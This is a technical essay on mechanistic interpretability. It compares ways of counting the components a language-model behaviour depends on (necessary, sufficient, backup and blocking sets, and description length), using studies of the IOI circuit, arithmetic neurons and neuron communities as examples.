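When several explanations fit a network equally well, researchers usually prefer the smallest, but which one is smallest depends on how they count. The literature has at least five views of what an explanation must cover, and each leads to a different count. The table applies them to the Nobel network, where either head P or head B can supply neuron U, and to the IOI task in GPT-2 small.

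| What the explanation should cover | Nobel network | IOI task |
|---|---|---|
| Components that the behavior fails without | 1 (U) | Excludes the three name movers, whose joint removal costs only 5 percent |
| The smallest set that works alone | 2 (U with P or B) | At most 13 heads, with every MLP layer left on |
| Everything the model uses or can fall back on | 3 (U, P and B) | At least 26 heads |
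| What takes over after each failure | 3, plus the rule that B replaces P | 3 name movers, 8 backups, and how the backups' contributions change |
| Every set that works alone | 2 sets | 20 sets of edges so far |

### The case for and against each view

Counting the components that a behavior fails without follows an old idea of causation. David Hume, and later David Lewis in 1973, held roughly that a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. Mueller (2024) observes in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that interpretability researchers rely on this counterfactual theory when they change a component and look for a change in the output. The count needs no search, and two researchers who use the same ablation, prompts and threshold will get the same list. Its main weakness is that it can miss redundant components. If ten components contribute equally and the threshold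 is 6, the list is empty even though those ten components produce the whole behavior.

Mueller illustrates a second weakness with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depended on ducking, and ducking depended on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. Dependence is therefore not always transitive, so a component can affect a part that the behavior depends on and still have little effect on the output.

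Mueller examines a feature in layer 3 of Pythia 70M that promotes the next item in a numbered list. A feature is a direction in a layer's output that an auxiliary network has picked out as interpretable. An earlier circuit included this feature but nothing that fed into it. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's own activation as the target and found features for single numbers in layer 0, lists of numbers in layer 1 and increasing sequences in layer 2. These features explain how the model recognizes a sequence, but a search based only on the final output had missed them. Keeping every such local dependency would make the graph too large to read, so Mueller describes a trade-off between keeping the description short and including everything explanatory.

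The best argument for the smallest sufficient set is that someone can read all of it. Gao and colleagues expect an interpretable model to perform each behavior in a compact circuit that works alone. Their circuit for closing a quoted string in Python code has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to draw in full. The MIB benchmark from Mueller and colleagues also gives a method a better score if its circuits match the model at small sizes. Chen, Jin and colleagues object that such benchmarks presume a single essential core. Their objection is only partly fair, since two different circuits of equal size and faithfulness would get the same score. A more serious objection is that a set can work alone by a route the intact model does not use, as the three-edge IOI chain may do.

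Wang and colleagues argue for a larger set with an example of two identical circuits that run in parallel, where either is enough. One circuit would be faithful, but they want the explanation to include both because the model uses both. Their argument applies to copies that are active together. Their completeness test compares the circuit with the model after components are removed, so it also counts backups that do nothing until other components fail. Their informal definition of completeness excludes these backups because it covers only the nodes "used to perform the task". The argument for the test is that a circuit that passes it predicts what the model does after damage. But it is hard to know when to stop adding components, since even the 26-head circuit left gaps of up to 87 percent of the full model's logit difference.

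Gong and colleagues treat the explanation as an account of how causal responsibility reorganizes when part of the circuit fails. In the IOI task, removing the name movers nearly triples the backups' combined direct contribution to the logit difference, from 0.57 to 1.68. A list of heads would not include this change. But the account grows with the number of failures it covers. The three name movers alone can fail in seven combinations, and the circuit's 26 heads in about 67 million. McGrath and colleagues point out that self-repair protects against a kind of damage that never occurs in normal use, so a description of normal operation could leave out most of these failures.

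Chen, Jin and colleagues regard each set they find as one of many equally valid ways of doing the task. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) supports this for attention heads. It trains a gate for each head, sorts the heads into helpful, interfering and irrelevant ones, and finds several sufficient groups with little overlap. Mahdavi and colleagues also found that sufficient sets were not unique in their fly simulations, so they want researchers to describe the whole collection of sets, including how their size varies with the tolerated error and which neurons can fill the same role.

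The objection to this view is that many sets may carry out the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* concludes that repeated searches sample from a class of interchangeable circuits. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines an interpretation as a small causal graph that explains the model's much larger one, and an implementation as the set of circuits that share an interpretation. The twenty IOI sets would be a single implementation if they shared an interpretation, but there is no evidence yet that they do.

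### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers of causation distinguish two kinds of redundancy, overdetermination and preemption. In one example, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit at the same moment and either would have been enough to break it, the shattering is overdetermined. If Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's then passes through the place where the bottle stood, Suzy's throw preempts Billy's. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) defines preemption as a case where two routes could each have produced the outcome but only one operates, because something stops the other.

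Two heads that both copy "Nobel" in the intact model overdetermine the answer. Mueller classifies backup heads and the hydra effect as preemption. He wrote in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and he expected the effects of components active together to usually add up, so that each would be measurable. Two later findings fit overdetermination. Edin and colleagues found attention scores whose joint ablation did more damage than the sum of the separate ablations, and Chen, Yang and colleagues found OR gates in GPT-2 small where removing one input did almost nothing.

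Mueller expects that, in a case of preemption, single ablations will find the component that acted and miss only the backup. That is true only if the backup compensates for just part of the ablation's effect. In Pythia-1B, where later components more than compensated for the ablated heads, single ablations could miss both.

McGrath and colleagues ask which component is responsible for the output in such a case: the layer that had the effect in the intact network, or the components that compensate after its removal. They suggest Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causation as a way to answer. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) describes the modified version of the definition. A set of variables is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

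- The variables had the values in question, and the outcome occurred.
- Changing the set would have prevented the outcome, with some other variables (possibly none) held at the values they actually had.
- No smaller part of the set meets the second condition.

The variables held fixed are called witnesses. In the preemption story, the witness is the fact that Billy's rock never touched the bottle. If we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock breaks the bottle whether or not Billy throws. In the overdetermined story, neither throw meets the second condition alone, but the two together do, so the pair is the cause and each throw is part of it.

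In a language model, the same test means ablating the components that acted while holding the backups at their intact outputs. Gong and colleagues did this on the IOI task. Ablating the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, and freezing the eight documented backups at their intact outputs lowered it by a further 0.57, to about 1.72. Suppose the behavior works if the logit difference is at least 2. Ordinary ablation would then show that the model can do without the name movers, while the test with witnesses would identify them, or some of them, as a cause. On this reading, the answer to McGrath and colleagues is that the component that acted is responsible. Unlike Billy, however, the IOI backups already contribute a little in the intact model.

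One can object that the test relies on a state the network never enters, in which the name movers are missing and the backups fail to react. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) discusses the same objection to the bottle story, where the test relies on a state in which Suzy does not throw and Billy throws but somehow misses. If we rule that state out, Suzy's share of responsibility falls from 1 to 1/2.

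These shares come from a definition by Hana Chockler and Halpern that gives each cause a degree of responsibility instead of a yes-or-no verdict. The degree is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. If a candidate wins a vote 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6 to 5, each of the six winning voters has degree 1.

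For a monotonic behavior whose components are all active, *k* + 1 is the size of the smallest minimal blocking set that contains the component. Each of the ten equal components therefore has degree 1/10 at a threshold of 1, 1/5 at 6, 1/2 at 9 and 1 at 10. The degree rises gradually with the threshold, whereas the number of individually necessary components jumps from zero to ten at a threshold of 10. However, the degree does not measure the size of an explanation. *Responsibility and blame* proposes it as a measure of fault tolerance, since a system is fragile if any one component has a high degree.

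### Counting components and measuring description length

A longer list of components does not always need a much longer explanation. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so there are 487,344 ways to choose three of them, and specifying the three name movers takes log₂(487,344) ≈ 19 bits. Specifying eleven heads takes about 53 bits. The description of what the heads do gets longer only if the added heads work differently.

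In the IOI circuit, only four of the eight backup heads closely resemble name movers, and the other four work in three different ways. The table compares four possible accounts, assuming for illustration that each sentence of description takes 250 bits.

| Account | Heads | Bits to name the heads and sort them into groups | Sentences | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 3 | 19 | 1 | 269 |
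| Eleven heads that all work as name movers | 11 | 53 | 1 | 303 |
| Three name movers and eight backups that copy in the same way | 11 | 60 | 2 | 560 |
| Three name movers and eight backups of the four kinds above | 11 | 70 | 5 | 1,320 |

The second sentence in the third row explains when the backups become important. In the last row, one sentence covers the name movers and the four similar backups, three cover the other kinds of backup, and one explains when the backups become important. Going from three heads to eleven makes the explanation only 13 percent longer if the added heads all work as name movers. Among the accounts with eleven heads, the longest is more than four times the length of the shortest. The length also depends on the level of detail. If "copies an earlier name" were detailed enough, the same words could describe all eight backups, and the last account would be as short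 as the third.

The number of bits assigned to a sentence is the weak point of any such calculation. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* separates the length of the structure's description, which depends only on the model, from the length of the parts' interpretation, which depends on the interpreter's frame of reference. In the table, the bits for naming are of the first kind and the 250 bits are of the second. Choosing a finer unit sharply increases the first kind. Naming the 1,158 edges of set A, one of the two edge sets that Chen, Jin and colleagues compared, takes about 7,200 bits, not counting any explanation of what the edges do.

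Some methods search for short descriptions directly. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) splits a network's weights into pieces and looks for the split that minimizes the total complexity, in bits, of the pieces used on each input. Only pieces that causally influence the output on that input count toward the total, so a fully dormant backup would add nothing to it on ordinary text. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which has a similar aim, cautions that a short description of the weights in use is only a proxy for a short description of their computation, and that there is still no general, principled measure of how simple a piece's computation is.

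Description length is therefore the better definition of explanation size, but component counts are easier to compare between studies. A count is a reasonable substitute when the components are all of one kind and each needs its own description. It overstates explanation size when many components do the same job, and understates it when one component, such as an MLP layer, does many different jobs.

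### Which count suits which purpose

To predict the intact model's behavior, a researcher needs the components that act on ordinary inputs, including those that make the right answer less likely, but not those that stay dormant. The relevant count is therefore the size of a small set that matches the model prompt by prompt. The count can't predict behavior on new kinds of input, but a good description of how the components work can. Wang and colleagues reasoned that, if the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, it should make more errors when both names repeat. They tested prompts with an added middle sentence that mentioned Mary again, so that both names appeared twice. The model ranked the wrong name above the right one on 23.4 percent of these prompts, compared with 0.7 percent of the original ones. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate fell to 0.4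 percent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these failures without the circuit.

To disable a behavior, a researcher needs a blocking set, so the relevant count is the size of the smallest one. Neither the sufficient set nor the list of backups gives this number. Ablating the 11 name movers and backups still leaves about half of the logit difference, so they are not a blocking set if the behavior only requires the right name to score higher than the wrong one. The researcher also has to check for side effects. Gong and colleagues measured these on unrelated text. Removing the name movers and the documented backups changed the model's predictions by a KL divergence of 0.09, while removing the name movers and eight heads chosen only for their large effect after the first removal changed them by 0.47.

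An explanation used to predict how a damaged or pruned model behaves has to include the components that matter after that particular removal. If an engineer plans to prune the three name movers, the explanation has to include their backups but not the backups of the induction heads. If the engineer has not yet decided what to prune, the relevant count is the number of components that belong to at least one minimal sufficient set, which is much harder to find.

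### Numbers and settings to publish with a count

A component count means little without the settings of the test:

- The unit, the total number of units in the model, and the parts that always stay on.
- Whether the test keeps only the selected edges or every outgoing edge of their source components. In Pythia-1.4B, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that the accuracy of the shared core was 85 percentage points higher when the test kept every outgoing edge.
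- The replacement value for ablated components and the inputs it came from.
- The score, the tolerance, and the score with everything ablated.
- The prompts used for the search and the separate prompts used for the test.
- The search method, the number of runs, and what changed between runs.

With those settings fixed, these numbers cover the purposes above:

- The number of components whose removal alone breaks the behavior.
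- The size of the smallest sufficient set found, at several tolerances. A paper should also say which of the four standards of minimality defined by Hadad and colleagues the set meets, and give a lower bound if there is one. Mahdavi and colleagues describe their own sizes as the best found and not as proven minimums.
- The size of the smallest blocking set found, and the damage its removal does to other tasks.
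- The number of components that matter only after a removal, with the removal named.
- The number of components shared by all the sets found, and the number that appear in at least one.
- The number of components that work against the behavior.
- The number of different descriptions needed to cover the components.

If a paper reports only two of these numbers, the sizes of the smallest sufficient set and the smallest blocking set are the most useful pair, because neither can replace the other. Punzo and colleagues found that a model can need thousands of edges to reproduce a behavior and still lose almost all of it when a researcher ablates 20.

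## Checking a claim that a behavior needs few components, or many

A paper may report one count without making clear which of these quantities it measured. The table lists eight checks, roughly in the order a reader can make them. Each row gives an error to look for, whether it raises or lowers the count, and the pattern it leaves in the results.

| Check | Possible error | Effect on the count | Sign in the data |
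|---|---|---|---|
| Unit counted | Many units share one signal | Lowers the number of individually necessary units and raises the size of a complete set | Removing one unit does nothing, but removing the shared signal does a lot |
| State of the model | Repair or interchangeable parts hide a component while the model is intact | Lowers a single-ablation count | The component's effect grows once others are gone |
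| Replacement value | The ablation gives later layers an input they never normally receive | Usually raises both counts | Zero and mean ablation disagree, or removing a group does less damage than removing part of it |
| Tolerance | The pass mark is very lenient or very strict | A strict mark raises the size of a sufficient set and lowers the size of a blocking set | The count shifts when the mark does |
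| Joint removal | The researchers removed components only one at a time | Lowers it | The joint loss exceeds the sum of the separate losses |
| Repeated search | One search keeps a single copy of each duplicate, or the paper pools the results of many searches | One search lowers a keep-only count, and pooling raises it | Different runs return different sets that all work |
| Random sets of equal size | The test is so easy that almost any set passes | Lowers it | Random sets score about as well as the chosen one |
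| Other tasks | The set includes parts that every task needs | Raises it | Removing the set damages unrelated tasks as much as its own |

### One group of neurons, five counts

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, provide a good case for the first few checks. They searched Llama-3.1-8B for neurons that repeatedly matter on the same prompts and found a group of six, one in each of six layers, that favors words beginning with a vowel after "an". They ablated all the other neurons in those layers, except four that matter on a large share of all prompts. They then ran the model with each subset of the six left active, scoring each subset by the average KL divergence from the intact model's predictions on 100 prompts.

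| Members of the group kept | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| Layers 14 and 5 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| Layer 14 | 0.68 |
| All except layers 14 and 5 | 0.65 |
| All except layers 14, 5 and 12 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The paper describes six neurons, but none of them is individually necessary. With a tolerance of 0.2, the paper's limit for sufficiency, the smallest sufficient set has two neurons, and the smallest set whose removal breaks the behavior also has two. With a tolerance of 0.7, one neuron is sufficient, and breaking the behavior takes three removals. The number of neurons can therefore be reported as zero, one, two, three or six, depending on the definition and the tolerance.

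All these numbers come from a model that has already lost most of the MLP computation in six layers, while its attention heads and its other 26 layers still work. The researchers also chose the 100 prompts from those on which the group had already passed their tests. Redundancy also differs between groups. In another group, which copies a name from earlier in the text, ablating one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

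Ablating neurons one at a time can also find none necessary when the behavior depends on a single direction shared by many neurons. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports a unit that distinguishes function words, such as "the", from content words. Ablating it changed the model's predictions by less than a thousandth of a nat, and many other units carry the same distinction. Removing the direction that encodes this distinction from the whole output of the first layer harmed predictions 148 times as much as removing a random direction of equal length.

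### When removing less does more damage

Shilov and colleagues also ablated the six neurons in the otherwise intact model, on 8,000 prompts ending in "an", and got a median divergence of 4.99. When they ablated nearly all of the 86,016 neurons in the same layers, the median was 3.15. One explanation is that some of the other neurons counteract the six. Another is that zeroing only the six gave later layers a combination of inputs they never normally receive. In either case, measuring the damage from removing a few components overestimates how much the model depends on them.

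Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, found a similar reversal in two published circuits, the IOI circuit and one that completes a phrase with a later year. When they replaced activations with those from a matched prompt, replacing only the circuit's edges moved the score further from the full model's than replacing every edge did. A likely reason is that a model with every activation replaced gives its normal answer to the other prompt, whereas a partial replacement mixes the two prompts. The reversal disappeared under zero ablation. They conclude that a knockout score alone cannot establish a circuit's quality.

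Unnatural ablations usually make a behavior seem to need more components, because the researcher has to keep parts that only supply a constant. The three-edge IOI chain may be an exception, since zero ablation seems to have created a shortcut that the intact model does not use.

### Pooling across prompts

Joint removals and repeated searches reveal components that a single count misses. Pooling prompts can instead make the count too high. Suppose half the prompts in a dataset rely on one set of 100 edges, the other half rely on another set of 100, and the two sets share 30. A circuit that works on the whole dataset needs 170 edges, although no prompt uses more than 100.

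*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* shows that this pooling occurs in practice, including in mixtures other than addition and box questions. Across all the pairs of tasks that the researchers mixed, 88 to 99 percent of the resulting circuit's edges also belonged to the circuit for one task or the other. They fixed every circuit at 5 percent of the model's edges, so the merger affects which edges a circuit contains, not how many.

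The sign to look for is a circuit that fails on one kind of prompt within its own task. In the same study, the task for Qwen2.5-7B was to name the object in one of several boxes, given a list of what each box held. The circuit found using questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

### Random sets of equal size

A set of 20 heads that passes a test is weak evidence of a compact mechanism if most sets of 20 heads would pass. Shi and colleagues turn this comparison into statistical tests. They also propose three stricter tests that an ideal circuit should pass:

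- **Equivalence.** The circuit should score higher than the full model on about half the prompts. A circuit that scores 0.01 lower on every prompt fails, although its average is almost perfect.
- **Independence.** After a researcher removes the circuit, the remaining model's scores should have no statistical relation to the full model's scores.
- **Minimality.** Removing any edge should matter more than removing a useless one. To estimate the effect of a useless edge, they add a random path to the circuit, delete one of its new edges and record the change. For the IOI circuit they did this 10,000 times.

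| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits compiled from known programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction, in a small model | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation, in a small model | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI, in GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |
| Later year, in GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |

Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test detected no difference, so passing is easier with fewer prompts. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss a real difference. The failures on the minimality test indicate that the component counts are too high. Shi and colleagues could delete about 20 percent of the edges in the IOI circuit, and about half of those in the later-year circuit, with little change in faithfulness.

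The IOI circuit is still far from arbitrary, since it was significantly more faithful than random circuits that contained 90 percent of the model's edges. Random circuits can also reveal alternatives to the published one. If a behavior has only one minimal sufficient set, a random circuit should work only when it contains that set. In the example with ten equal components and a threshold of 6, all 45 sets of eight work, but only 6 of them contain all six components of a given published circuit. The other 39 work despite missing at least one of those components, so the published circuit is not the only minimal sufficient set.

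The random sets have to resemble the set being tested. A random draw from all of a model's components will consist mostly of attention heads, so comparing it with a circuit made mostly of MLP layers would make the circuit look better than it is.

### Whether the set belongs to the task

A set can outperform random sets because it contains parts that the model needs for every task. Li and Subramani tested for this on six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions, in five models. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the 10 percent of units with the highest attribution scores, and they defined the task's circuit as the units that appear in at least half of those sets. They measured consistency as the share of a prompt's set that belongs to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they compared the loss of accuracy on a task when they ablated its own circuit with the loss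 when they ablated each of the other tasks' circuits.

| Unit | Ranking method | Consistency (median) | Extra loss from ablating the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | Averaged gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP layers | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | Averaged gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

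Circuits of heads and MLP layers recur from prompt to prompt, and ablating them usually does more damage than ablating random sets with the same mix of units. But ablating another task's circuit does almost as much damage as ablating the task's own. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits found with averaged gradients share 17 components. Fourteen are MLP layers and three are heads, one of which attends mostly to the beginning-of-text token. A set of 50 components that addition is claimed to need may therefore include many that any task would need. However, ablating the components found only in the addition circuit removed 95 percent of the accuracy on addition and 25 percent on the other tasks.

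Neuron circuits are specific to their tasks but vary from prompt to prompt, so the number of neurons in a task's circuit depends heavily on the share of prompts for which a neuron must appear to be included. When that threshold was raised from 50 to 85 percent, almost no neurons qualified. The IOI neuron circuits were an exception to this specificity, because ablating them left accuracy on IOI unchanged.

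Changing the ranking method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. For the same task, the circuits of heads and MLP layers found by the two methods had an overlap ratio of 0.23, while circuits for different tasks found with averaged gradients had a ratio of 0.56.

### Name moving with 0, 3 or 11 heads

A paper could truthfully report that name moving in the IOI task needs 0, 3 or 11 heads, depending on the test. The figures below come from Wang et al. and Gong et al.

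| Heads | Evidence for the figure | Limits of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ablating one name mover lowers the logit difference by about 0.1 out of 2.57 on average, and ablating all three lowers it by 5 or 11 percent | It shows that the model can do without these heads, and nothing about which heads do the work in the intact model |
| 3 | These heads add the most to the answer in the intact model, and a 13-head circuit that includes them and no backups comes within 0.1 of the full model | It does not predict what happens after a removal |
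| 11 | Ablating the three name movers and eight backups together costs 1.30, about twice the sum of the separate losses | Half of the logit difference remains, and the number of backups depends on a 2 percent cutoff |

Repair and interchangeable parts lower the first figure. The first figure's value of zero also depends on the threshold. If any loss of 0.05 counted as damage, one or more of the three heads might be necessary. The second figure may be slightly high. Within the 26-head circuit, ablating the third name mover after the other two raised the score, so a search for the smallest circuit might keep only two name movers.

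The figure of 11 comes from a model that had already lost its name movers, so it is too high as a description of the intact model. It is also too low as a count of everything the model can fall back on. All three figures cover only name moving, because other heads find the repeated name.

An accurate claim would be that, on these sentence templates, three heads do most of the name moving in the intact model, and at least some of eight others take over part of it when those three are removed.

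### Thousands of neurons for arithmetic

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Each heuristic is a neuron that responds to a simple pattern and raises the scores of answers that fit it. For example, one neuron in Llama 3 8B favors answers between 150 and 180 on subtraction prompts. For each of the four operators, they count 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, or 3,200 in total. Their procedure matched 91 percent of these neurons to at least one heuristic.

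They reached this figure in four steps:

1. They replaced each neuron's value with its value on a different arithmetic prompt, one neuron at a time, and ranked the neurons by the effect.
2. They kept the top 200 in each middle and late layer, along with the important heads and the early MLP layers, and set everything else to its mean. The model still scored close to its full performance.
3. They zeroed all the neurons of one heuristic. On prompts that fit the heuristic, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from about 95 percent.
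4. For each prompt, they zeroed neurons from all the heuristics that fit it. This did much more damage than zeroing the same number of neurons from other heuristics. In Pythia-6.9B, zeroing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

Redundancy could distort the number in both directions. The ranking comes from removing one neuron at a time, so two interchangeable neurons would both rank low and the top 200 could leave out both. The keep-only test would not detect this if the neurons it kept were enough for addition. The number of neurons able to help with addition may therefore be higher than 3,200.

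The smallest sufficient set, however, may have far fewer than 3,200 neurons. The researchers applied the same cutoff to every layer and did not show that each neuron is needed. They also pooled the neurons over many prompts, and the fourth experiment suggests that each prompt depends on far fewer. In the main experiments, they did not search repeatedly for other sufficient sets.

The modest loss in the third experiment is consistent with several heuristics supporting each answer. Nikankin and colleagues give this explanation, and add that some neurons do not respond to every prompt that fits their pattern. The loss does not establish self-repair, because the same result would occur if the heuristics' contributions simply added up to more than the model needs to answer correctly.

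The keep-only test's score is lenient because it starts from the correct answer's logit divided by the highest logit. If the correct answer has a logit of 24 and a wrong one has 25, this ratio is 0.96, although the model gives the wrong answer, which is about 2.7 times as probable as the right one.

Later work supports the idea of a limited set of neurons. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) searched three Llama 3 models for arithmetic neurons, using equations, word problems and Python code separately, and kept only the neurons found in all three formats. For addition and subtraction in the 8B model, about 100 to 500 neurons per layer, a range that includes the original 200, brought the score near the full model's. Random sets of the same size did much worse. The test left all the attention heads and early layers on and used the same lenient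 score. The heuristic labels were less stable than the neurons. Only 54 percent of the shared addition neurons, and 20 to 25 percent for the other operators, had exactly the same labels in all three formats.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller number, 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that compute sums. Ablating them reduced accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 percent. Keeping them and ablating every other neuron in that layer left 86 percent. Most of the lost accuracy came from sums of two large numbers, which suggests that the selection missed some neurons and that 28 may be slightly low. The result is compatible with the figure of 3,200 because the 28 neurons cover one step in one layer, and every other layer stayed intact.

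The bigger disagreement is about how to describe what the neurons do. The 28 neurons fall into six clusters, each tracking the sum modulo a different number (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100). The neurons in a cluster add up to a vector whose angle gives the remainder. Many of Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics also concern remainders, so the two accounts may describe some of the same neurons, one treating them as separate rules and the other as parts of a single method. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) also argues for a single method, in GPT-J, one of the models that Nikankin and colleagues studied. It describes the model as placing each number on a helix and combining the two helices into one for the sum. According to *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), a unified account is still missing.

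A claim that addition needs many neurons is therefore well supported, while a claim that it needs many unrelated rules is much less certain.

### When redundancy upsets the ranking

In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) studied how redundancy affects the ranking of components by apparent importance. Ye trained small transformers to reverse or sort lists of numbers. Each model had four layers, with four heads and an MLP in each, for a total of 20 components. Ye ranked the components once by the size of the loss gradient with respect to their weights, and once by how much ablating each one alone reduced accuracy on lists longer than those in training.

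The gradient and ablation rankings agreed fairly well for reversal, with an average rank correlation of 0.72, but poorly for sorting, with 0.27. Ye calls a component a "Gradient Bloat" if it ranks at least six places higher by gradient than by ablation, and a "Hidden Hero" if it ranks at least six places lower. In the sorting models, most of the Bloat heads were in the second layer and most of the Hero heads were in the last.

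Ablating a single Bloat in a sorting model lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 points, while ablating a model's Bloats together lowered it by 43.8 points. Ye reports this as 14 times the damage that the individual results predict, but that ratio divides the joint loss by the loss from one component, when it should use the sum of the separate losses. The ten sorting models had 35 Bloat heads, or 3.5 per model. If the joint test removed all of them, the separate losses would add up to about 11 points and the ratio would be about 4, which is still good evidence of redundancy.

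The claim in the paper's title that redundancy "inverts" attribution is too strong. The correlation was negative in only one of the ten sorting models (−0.18) and zero in another.

Ye treats single ablation as the true measure of importance and concludes that the gradient overvalues the Bloats. For sorting, the joint ablation suggests that the Bloats matter a great deal as a group, so their high gradient ranking was correct and single ablation undervalued them. Ye also found that ablating the top two Bloats in each sorting model lowered performance by an average of 25.4 points, compared with 13.9 for the top two Heroes, which supports this reading, although the results varied widely between models.

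This doesn't make gradients a reliable test for redundancy, since they can still miss interchangeable parts like the two heads in the Nobel example.

The experiment also does not prove that the Bloats compensate for one another. A list counts as correct only if every number is in the right place, so each removal might reduce the model's margin without causing an error until several are combined. The difference between removing one Bloat and removing all of them also varied between models trained in the same way. In one model, removing a single Bloat lowered accuracy by 9 points on average, and removing all of them lowered it by 14. In another, removing a single Bloat raised accuracy by half a point on average, but removing all of them lowered it from 73 percent to zero.
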